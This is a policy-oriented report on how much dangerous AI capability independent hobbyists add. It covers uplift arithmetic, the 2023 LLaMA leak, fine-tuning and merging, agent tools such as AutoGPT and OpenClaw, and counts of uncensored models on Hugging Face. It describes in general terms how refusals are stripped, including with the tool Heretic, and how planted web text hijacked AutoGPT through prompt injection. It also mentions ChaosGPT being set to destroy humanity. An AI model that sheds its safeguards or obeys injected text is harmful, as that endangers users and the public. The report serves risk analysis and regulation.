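# How much dangerous AI capability comes from hobbyists and independent tinkerers

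## Who counts as an independent actor, and how uplift is measured

Many people work on artificial intelligence without the backing of a company, university or government. Some download models that companies publish and retrain them at home. Others look for prompts that get a chatbot to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. Amateur biologists in home and community laboratories can also ask an AI model for help with experiments. How much dangerous AI capability comes from these people, and how much do they get ready-made from the institutions that built the models?

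How much danger independent people add matters for regulation, because most AI safety rules address large developers. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review, and a California State Assembly analysis describes its targets as developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. No hobbyist comes near either figure. In Europe, the AI Act puts duties on "deployers" of AI systems but exempts personal non-professional use, in both Recital 13 (European Commission edition) and Article 2(10) (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Yet anyone can download certain powerful models and alter them. These rules therefore leave a large gap if independent people add a lot of danger of their own, but they are aimed at roughly the right people if most of the danger is already in the models that developers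 release.

### Models, weights and safeguards

Training a leading AI model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts. Even Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, took 3.3 million hours of graphics processor time, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) priced at around $6 million. So independent actors almost always start from a *base model*, which somebody else, usually a company or large laboratory, has already trained.

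Independent actors start with a file of a model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Training adjusts these numbers. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but the term is imprecise because developers usually don't release the training data and code. Published weights can't be recalled. Deleting them from a hosting site stops many casual users, but copies on other people's disks keep working. The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

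*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour. A skilled developer can do it on a single machine, but the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise even to run (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can train the model to refuse these requests or add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Neither kind of safeguard holds up well once the weights are public. Whoever runs the model decides which filters to use. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo trained-in safeguards in any model, so developers can at best make removing them onerous.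 Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened safeguards.

An *uncensored model* is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, without altering the model. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Jailbreaks also work on closed models, but there the company can watch for them, patch the weakness and ban the account, whereas no one else can patch an uncensored model stored on someone's own computer.

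### Who is independent

An *independent actor* is a person or informal group, of any skill level or motive, working on AI or biology without a company, university or state directing the work. For example, an engineer at an AI company counts if she releases an altered model at the weekend on her own initiative, even though her employer paid for much of her training.

Some cases sit on the border, and it helps to settle them in advance:

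- A volunteer collective counts for as long as its members choose the work themselves. Once it incorporates and hires staff, its later output is a company's.
- A student's own project counts. A thesis on a topic the supervisor set, run on the university's machines, does not.
- Where a hobbyist later sells the work, the date decides. What she made before there was a business is independent.
- A three-person firm does not count. This is a little pedantic, since three people in a firm may have less money than one well-paid hobbyist, and SB 53's revenue threshold passes over both. Such firms are best recorded as near misses.
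- A loose band of fraudsters counts. Hackers working to an intelligence service's orders do not, and nor does a gang with managers and a payroll, which is a company in all but registration.

The definition ignores skill, so skill needs a separate scale. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit an open-weight model into four tiers. Ordinary users run published tools without changing the weights. Skilled developers fine-tune on one machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software agents around it. Well-resourced actors have money, data and expertise comparable to those of the model's original developer. Most independent actors belong in the first two tiers. The lowest level on any such scale is the *novice*, a person with little or no training in the task at hand.

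### Four kinds of contribution

An independent actor can add to the danger in four ways.

1. *A new ability.* The altered model can do something harmful that the base model could not do at all, for example because somebody fine-tuned it on specialist data it had never seen.
2. *The removal of a restriction.* The base model had the ability and refused to use it. After the alteration, or under the jailbreak, it complies.
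3. *Wider distribution.* More people get hold of what already exists. The typical figure here is the *redistributor*, who repackages another person's model so that it runs easily on ordinary computers.
4. *Harmful use.* Somebody uses the model to hurt people.

Removing a model's safeguards exposes abilities it already has. If someone strips the refusals out of a model that knows a lot of virology, that knowledge still came from the developer's training run. Tse and colleagues report evidence that the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, widens as models get larger. A hobbyist could therefore repeat the same work on each new generation of models and release more dangerous capability each time, with all of the increase coming from the developers. The hobbyist still contributes something, because the unaltered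 model would have refused to help anyone who couldn't find a jailbreak.

A person with no technical skill can use a model without safeguards, because one capable team can remove them and publish the result for everybody else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models with disabled safeguards already circulate. They add that open-weight models tend to pass between many parties, often in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable when one eventually causes harm.

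### The arithmetic of uplift

*Uplift* is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with what they could otherwise use. Institutions use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from AI as uplift, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which uses the word for how much AI could help bad actors carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between model versions, without measuring human performance.

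Let *p*₀ be the chance of success without the tool and *p*₁ the chance with it. Uplift can be measured as a ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀, or as a difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same tool.

| Invented group | People, one attempt each | Chance without tool | Chance with tool | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 |
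| Trained people | 10 | 30% | 60% | 2 | 30 points | 3 |

The tool doubles the chance of success in both groups, but it produces three extra successes among the ten trained people and one among the thousand novices. It would take 3,000 novices to produce three extra successes.

The number of successes is still not the amount of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm as a product:

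expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

AI's contribution is this product with AI minus the same product without it. Changing any term can change the result. Suppose the tool also leads another 1,000 novices to try. Novices would then make 2,000 attempts at a 0.2% success rate, producing four successes instead of one, which puts them level with the trained group. But if each success by a trained person does ten times the harm of a novice's, the trained group is ahead by ten to one.

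One reason a novice's chance of success might be as low as 0.1% is that hard tasks have many steps, and all of them have to work. Anterola and colleagues model a cyberattack this way, multiplying the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. If a hypothetical task has five steps and a novice has a 25% chance at each, the chance of finishing is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about 0.1%. A tool that raises the chance at one step to 50% doubles the total to about 0.2%. Even a tool that guarantees success at that step raises the total to only about 0.4%, because the other four steps are as hard as before.

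AI may not always help skilled attackers most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by attackers of different strengths. They distinguished between a higher chance of success per attack ("efficacy uplift"), more attacks ("volume uplift"), and the ability to go after richer or better-defended victims ("target uplift"). The AI systems of the time raised expected harm in seven of the nine, but did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The inputs were estimates, from human experts for one scenario and largely from language models standing in for experts for the others, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

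The four kinds of contribution fit into the formula. A new ability raises the chance of success or the harm each success does. Removing a restriction lets people who could not get past the safeguards have the higher chance of success that the base model already made possible, and distribution extends that chance to more of them. Harmful use is the attempt itself. Anterola and colleagues account for the terms of release with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that the public can reach only through the developer's servers and can be higher for open weights. Their values are illustrative guesses.

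### Compliance, ability and harm

Tests of altered models often report a *compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, whether or not the answers are correct or useful. The rate is easy to measure but also easy to overinterpret. A high rate is evidence that somebody removed a restriction, but it doesn't show what the model can do, because a model that answers every request with confident nonsense has a compliance rate of 100%.

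Ability is whether the task gets done. Evaluators can test a model alone, on exam questions or simulated tasks, or give it to people and see whether they do better than people without it. The second method comes closer to measuring uplift, but the results depend heavily on the study's design. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to state how they decided who was a "novice". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measurements at key points along the procedure because a single pass-or-fail result loses a lot of information. In the five-step task above, a tool could double a novice's chance of success at one step, and the final tally of a small trial would almost certainly not show the improvement.

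A model's dangerous capability leads to harm only if someone has the motive and materials to use it and the victim's defences fail. Murray and colleagues therefore call capability assessments an imperfect proxy for risk. Conversely, a model of modest ability can do great harm where the task is easy and many people want to do it.

### Compared with what?

Every figure for uplift depends on *p*₀, which depends on what the person could already get elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues define *marginal risk* as the danger an open model adds beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. A model that recites facts about a pathogen that are already on Wikipedia adds almost no marginal risk by doing so. When they checked seven studies of misuse against this standard in early 2024, six had left out part of the comparison. They provisionally concluded that open models added little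 marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws, for which attackers had long had tools, but considerable marginal risk in the making of sexual images of real people without consent. The conclusion about software flaws is now dated, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

The baseline for measuring uplift keeps changing. Search engines now have AI built in, so a control group with "internet only" may be getting AI help unintentionally. The comparison should also include closed models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with open and closed models already available. The altered model fell short of OpenAI's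 closed model o3.

A hobbyist's uncensored model should be compared with the base model plus any working jailbreak, and with every other uncensored model already online. The first person to remove a strong new model's refusals may add something real, but the fiftieth adds almost nothing. This reasoning can mislead, though, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, small marginal risks can accumulate. If each new release makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before did, no single release looks important, but ten of them multiply the chance of success by 2.6.

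## The local-model community since the 2023 LLaMA leak

The hobbyists most likely to have added new abilities to language models are those who run models on their own computers. Their community dates from the leak of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters (individual weights). Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. A week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies spread through file-sharing networks, and one person submitted a request to add the link to Meta's own code repository, according to CyberScoop.

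The leaker only distributed LLaMA. The model had no safeguards to remove, because Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation or refuse requests. The leak also gave hobbyists a head start of only a few months. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates published the weights of Falcon-40B in May, and on 18 July Meta released Llama 2, a stronger successor, to nearly anyone who accepted its licence. The leak mattered more than the short head start suggests if it helped persuade Meta to make that release.

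### What volunteers built

Volunteers first got the models running on computers that people already owned. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published an internal Google memo with a timeline of those weeks. According to the timeline, Artem Andreenko had LLaMA running nine days after the leak on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer about the size of a bank card, but it was too slow to be useful. Six days later, Georgi Gerganov had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook's ordinary processor.

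Gerganov's program, llama.cpp, relied on *quantisation*, which stores each weight less precisely. A model with 65 billion parameters takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits it takes up about 33, which fits on a well-equipped home computer. Researchers at IST Austria and ETH Zurich had already published GPTQ, a method for compressing large models to 3 or 4 bits per weight, the previous October. Volunteers refined the technique, including Iwan Kawrakow, who devised formats for llama.cpp that use more bits for the parts of a model that rounding harms most. Compression adds no ability and usually reduces it slightly, but it lets more people use what the base model can already do. Gerganov founded a company around the project in June 2023, so by the definition used here only its first three months count as his independent work, although unpaid contributors have kept improving the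 program since.

Hobbyists also merge models. They average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, with no further training. This often works because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the average of two such models is usually a usable model too. *Model soups* (2022), by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues at universities and companies, had already described the averaging, but hobbyists took merging much further. Charles Goddard wrote mergekit, the standard merging tool, and others stacked layers from two 70-billion-parameter models to make a single model of about 120 billion.

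By early 2024 merged models held many of the top places on a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some of their scores were inflated because the parent models had been trained on the test questions. But merging can also combine the parents' abilities in new ways. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the search for good ways to merge models and combined a Japanese-language model with mathematical ones, producing a model that was good at mathematics in Japanese.

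The handling of longer texts is the best example of hobbyists contributing an idea. LLaMA could read about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. It keeps track of word order by rotating pairs of numbers: for a token at position *m*, it turns pair *i* through an angle *m* × θ_i, where

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

with *b* = 10,000 and *d* the count of numbers that it rotates. The first pairs turn quickly and tell neighbouring tokens apart, while the last ones turn slowly and keep track of distant ones. Past the length used in training, the slow pairs reach angles that the model has never met, and its output falls apart.

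In June 2023 a hobbyist who went by kaiokendev reported a fix that divides every position by four, so that token 8,000 gets the angles of token 2,000, and then fine-tunes the model briefly. Researchers at Meta published the same idea within days and acknowledged the blog post. Another hobbyist, bloc97, pointed out on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA that the division also slows the fast pairs, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. To stretch the range by a factor *s*, bloc97 proposed multiplying *b* by s^(d/(d−2)) instead. The first pair has *i* = 0, so its angle per token stays at 1 whatever *b* is. For the last pair, the exponents cancel, so it slows by exactly a factor of *s*. The pairs in between slow by intermediate amounts, and the model can read further without fine-tuning.

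Bloc97, whose real name is Bowen Peng, turned the forum post into a research paper, *YaRN* (2023), with Jeffrey Quesnelle and two others. DeepSeek used the method to let its V3 model read longer texts, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss. This gain in ability started outside any institution, but it was a general one, as useful for reading contracts as for anything harmful.

### Who made fine-tuning cheap

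Corporate and university researchers invented the methods that let hobbyists retrain models at home. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published *LoRA* in 2021. Suppose one layer of a model has a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves these weights unchanged and trains a correction to them, which is the product of two smaller grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together the smaller grids have 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the original. In May 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published *QLoRA*, which keeps the base model in 4-bit form while training the correction. They fine-tuned the largest LLaMA in a day on one professional graphics card.

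Eric Wang's alpaca-lora, released ten days after the leak, is typical of what individuals did with such methods. Wang trained Meta's model using Microsoft's method and example instructions that Stanford had generated with an OpenAI model, and showed that the training took only hours on a single gaming card. The model, method and data all came from institutions, and Wang's contribution was to combine them in a form that anyone could repeat. People soon used such recipes for purposes ranging from role-play to removing refusals.

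### "No moat" and the "false promise"

Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the Google memo, according to Fortune (2023). He argued in April 2023 that open-source developers were overtaking both Google and OpenAI. A LoRA update cost about $100 and took less than a day to train. Updates also stack, so one person can add instruction-following and the next can add dialogue. Several simple updates can add up to a complex change, and Sernau expected small models to accumulate improvements until they overtook giant ones.

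The memo's evidence about quality relied heavily on people's impressions. Researchers at Berkeley had trained a chatbot called Koala for $100, and more than half the time users either preferred its answers to ChatGPT's or had no preference. The memo's timeline is also weaker evidence for hobbyists than it first appears. Of its nine dated entries after the leak, three feature individuals (Andreenko, Wang and Gerganov), who all made LLaMA cheaper to run or train. Volunteers wrote the conversations behind a fourth, Open Assistant. Universities, companies and research laboratories produced the other five.

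In May 2023 Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, including the team behind Koala, published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the outputs as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, more imitation data brought little or no improvement, while a larger base model helped a lot. The fine-tuned models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, which the raters had mistaken for knowledge.

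In one exception, Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on questions resembling a particular test, and its score on that test rose. Someone who wanted to misuse a model might use specialist data to add a narrow ability in the same way.

The memo got the larger question wrong, because the biggest models have kept their lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in July of that year that he disagreed with the memo's conclusions, according to *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real* (2023). Free models became serious competition, as Sernau expected, but companies built them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

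*The False Promise* is also dated, because imitation transfers much more ability when the student model is trained on long worked reasoning instead of finished answers. In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on just 1,000 worked solutions collected from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which a hobbyist could have paid for. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 59.6% on a test of graduate-level science, against 47% for Alibaba's own chat version, according to figures gathered by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Cheap fine-tuning can therefore raise a model's measured ability substantially, at least when the examples come from a stronger model and the base model already contains most of the scientific knowledge.

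### Training compute, side by side

Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 8.1 × 10^23 computing operations to train the largest Llama 2. For comparison, take Nous-Hermes-13B, a popular fine-tune of the leaked LLaMA from June 2023. Nous Research, then a volunteer collective, trained it mostly on text from OpenAI's GPT-4, using eight A100 chips that a company had lent for a little over 50 hours. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in the relevant format, so a generous estimate is

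8 chips × 50 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 4.5 × 10^20 operations

Training the largest Llama 2 took about 1,800 times as much computation as fine-tuning Nous-Hermes. Part of that gap reflects size, since the largest Llama 2 has over five times as many parameters as the model Nous worked on. Meta reported 135,168 chip-hours for training that model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is about 340 times the roughly 400 used for the fine-tune. The gap has widened for newer models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 13,000 times as many as Nous-Hermes.

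These ratios show who supplied the compute behind the ability, but they are a poor measure of how much a fine-tune matters. The s1-32B run used about seven chip-hours and still changed what the model could do on a hard test, and removing a model's refusals also takes little compute. Thousands of people can each fine-tune a model, but most of them start again from the same base, so their work doesn't add up to a new model, which Sernau's stacking argument required it to do.

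Scores for a later Nous model also suggest that outside fine-tuning rarely beats the original developer's. By 2025 Nous had become a company. Its DeepHermes 3, built on a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, scored 38% on the same science test, while Mistral's own chat version scored 46%. Exam scores may well not measure what Nous's users wanted from the model, but these show no sign of added knowledge.

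### AutoGPT and OpenClaw

Agent software is much stronger evidence that hobbyists add to AI capability. A language model on its own only produces text. An agent program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model chooses (such as a web search or a command on the computer), feeds back the result and repeats until the job is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this kind of added software *scaffolding*. Scaffolding can make a model far more autonomous without changing its weights.

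Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small games business, released AutoGPT at the end of March 2023. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop that alternated reasoning with actions, and within weeks more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. *ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues at Princeton and Google, had already used the basic loop, but Richards turned it into a tool that anyone could give any goal.

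AutoGPT mostly didn't work. It got stuck in loops, lost track of earlier steps and ran up bills. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. The security problem was more serious. In mid-2023 the firm Positive Security showed that text planted on a web page could make AutoGPT run an attacker's code on its user's machine. This attack, called *prompt injection*, works because a model can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads. Richards's company raised $12 million that October, so later versions of AutoGPT are a company's work.

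OpenClaw is the more impressive case. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had already built a successful software company, published the first version on his own in November 2025 and changed its name twice before the end of January. OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, saves notes between conversations, and periodically checks for work without being prompted. Users can connect it to their email, files and command line, and can add "skills" written by others.

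OpenClaw quickly drew attackers' attention. In early 2026 researchers found a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's OpenClaw if the user opened a malicious link. The firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills on the project's public marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, many built to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. Another firm, Wiz, found that Moltbook, another developer's social network for these agents, had exposed about 1.5 million access credentials. These problems mainly put OpenClaw's own users at risk.

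Companies absorbed the work within months. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said that a foundation would take over OpenClaw, with OpenAI's support. In March the chipmaker Nvidia announced a version with added security controls for businesses.

Steinberger removed restrictions on an existing ability. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released agents that could act on a computer about a year earlier, but had kept them fairly restricted through caution and product design. Steinberger's agent was always on, worked with whichever model the user chose and had as much access as the user granted, and it reached a very large number of people.

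Most of the agents' capability still came from the models they ran on. OpenClaw runs much the same loop as AutoGPT, but AutoGPT was only a curiosity, and companies spent nearly three years releasing better models before OpenClaw arrived and proved useful. People who run models at home also had to wait for those releases. In a talk for AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman recalled that no local model could work successfully inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, until Z.ai published GLM 4.5 in July 2025.

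The choice of model also has a large effect in tests of simulated hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attempt the same 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model. However, AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. If they lost track, better agent software, which a hobbyist could write, might get them further. DeepSeek also lowered the price of each attempt. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make many more attempts for the same money.

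### How far behind the frontier

What hobbyists can do therefore depends heavily on the quality of the models they can download. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the lag more precisely by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Between January and May 2026 the average lag was four months, up from three in its previous estimate, which covered 2023 to October 2025. The four-month lag rises to six if the open model must strictly outscore the closed one. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed developers don't release everything they have.

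How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can finish. AISI's tests and Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, both cover hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in Barry's analysis. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

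| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks | 93 days (177 for the best American one) |

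The largest of these models don't fit on home hardware. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters stored at 4 bits per parameter. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models of that size trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months, depending on the test. It warned that the real-world lag might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

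Osman's forecast implies a longer wait. According to another account of the talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Osman predicts that one such card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, and calls that date conservative. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. If Osman is right, a single home card will run a model with that level of skill almost two years after it first appeared.

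Companies set this lag, mainly by deciding which weights to release and when. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind, by Raschka's count. On 3 December, 29 days later, it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind, so the lag had grown by exactly the time that had passed. Anyone could fine-tune, merge or compress the model during that month, but the top open score didn't move. If volunteers could add much general ability, the lag should shrink between company releases, which it didn't do here. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a month is short and such indexes rarely test community models, so they could miss an improvement in some narrow skill.

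A company can also stop releasing weights. Meta, whose leaked model started this community, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own servers, so hobbyists don't have that model's weights to fine-tune.

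## Uncensored language models on Hugging Face

Many hobbyists who download a company's model want only to stop it from refusing requests. They have published thousands of models altered for this purpose, mostly on Hugging Face, where outsiders can count them. These hobbyists remove restrictions and distribute the results, but normally add no knowledge that the base model lacked.

### The first releases

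The first well-known uncensored models appeared within three months of the LLaMA leak. In April 2023 researchers at Microsoft and Peking University published WizardLM, a version of LLaMA that they fine-tuned to follow complicated instructions. Meta had never trained LLaMA to refuse anything, but WizardLM refused some requests because its training examples came from ChatGPT. In May a software engineer, Eric Hartford, released versions without these refusals.

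Hartford's Dolphin family followed in July. It began as an attempt to reproduce Orca, a model Microsoft had described in a paper but not released. The first Dolphin was also based on LLaMA, fine-tuned on answers from OpenAI's models, and Hartford later made versions from most of the major open-weight families. Application developers now use Dolphin more than any other uncensored family. It powers 30% of the applications that the AI security company 10a Labs identified in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026).

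Refusal is easy to remove because it is a shallow part of what a model has learned. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

### How many there are

10a Labs made the most detailed count. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for words commonly used to label uncensored models, in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything 15 prolific producers had published. They collected 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is the page and files for one model) dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify the repositories and remove false hits, which made up 30%. The remaining 12,360 comprised 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models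 and 178 datasets classified as malicious.

An earlier survey, Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts up to September 2025. Its total isn't directly comparable with 10a Labs' because it included models from 2023, which 10a Labs left out, and also searched for the word "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that nobody had altered to stop them refusing. The number of models altered by one popular method has also grown. NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024.

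These 8,608 models were still only about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face at Sokhansanj's cutoff. People had downloaded them 43.1 million times in total, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single small model from Alibaba. Both figures can count the same user more than once, because someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine downloads it again each time.

Which models hobbyists alter depends on what companies release. In 10a Labs' data, the share of new repositories built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family, and has stayed near half since. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's availability and wide use. Sokhansanj found bursts of new uncensored models after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023, and a slowdown in 2025 when fewer notable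 base models came out. This timing suggests that the models' underlying ability comes from the companies rather than the hobbyists.

Most of the altered models are small. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and gaming cards. But hobbyists alter larger models too, and by November 2026 Stokel-Walker could find altered versions of some of the strongest open-weight models on the site.

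### Makers and repackagers

10a Labs distinguishes producers, who remove a model's refusals, from redistributors, who pass on what producers have made public. It counted at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors, and only 24% of the producers also redistribute. It saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

Most producers do this casually. About 61% of them published only one uncensored model, although a committed group of 22 made 31% of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three redistributors made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. It describes itself as a team, runs a partly automated process and takes public requests in a forum with roughly 3,000 discussions. The smallest of the three is a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so uncensored models reach the public partly as a by-product of a general conversion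 service.

The originals have an average of 2.4 copies each (8,164 divided by 3,471), but the number varies a lot. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. Without that producer, the average is about 1.9.

A redistributor's copy is usually compressed with the quantisation methods that hobbyists refined in 2023, so it can run on a computer that couldn't hold the original. 10a Labs regards redistribution as the reason these models persist, because deleting a producer's repository leaves the copies online, on other accounts and in other formats.

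Sokhansanj's survey probably understates compressed models' share of downloads. They made up 47.5% of the repositories surveyed but only 10.1% of the downloads, and Sokhansanj concluded that people mostly want the full-size versions, which would suggest that copies matter less. But the account that 10a Labs ranks as the largest redistributor specialises in compressed copies, and it had 21.5% of all tracked downloads in Sokhansanj's own data. The low figure is probably due to the method, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from names and tags and counted a repository without such a label as uncompressed. The survey also had no data on downloads from other sites.

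Downloads are even more concentrated than repositories. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts served 85.8% of downloads, and five served 60.6%. Sokhansanj suggests that users prefer providers with an established reputation. That preference is reasonable, because a stranger's file can carry malware. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five malicious repositories, most of them labelled as uncensored models, that the site had disabled by 29 November 2026.

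Publishing an uncensored model makes the most difference to people who would never have made one themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone the finished model is different.

### Heretic, and what users were waiting for

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of how language models work internally. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann then released Heretic, a free program that automates the job. The process can take just a few minutes, according to WYSU, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. On Tse and colleagues' scale, a task that had required a skilled developer became one that an ordinary user could do.

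10a Labs counted about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of models made with Heretic rose from zero in October 2025 to 132 in November, over half of that month's originals. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Of the people who used Heretic, 49% stopped after one model, compared with 69% to 75% of those who used fine-tuning. One producer used Heretic to alter models from 72 families in 79 days.

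Heretic may not explain the whole increase. In early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the whole period, Heretic produced about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155, well above the old average of 89, came from other methods or from methods that 10a Labs couldn't identify. Some of these may be unlabelled Heretic output, since 21% of originals carry no sign of how they were made. But production was probably growing already, so the old average, taken over 22 months, probably understates the level it had reached by autumn 2025.

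10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out, so Heretic can't have started the acceleration.

10a Labs points instead to Ollama, a company-made program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama's library of ready-to-run models was maturing around the time the applications took off. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin's large share is also mainly due to Ollama, which offers it by default.

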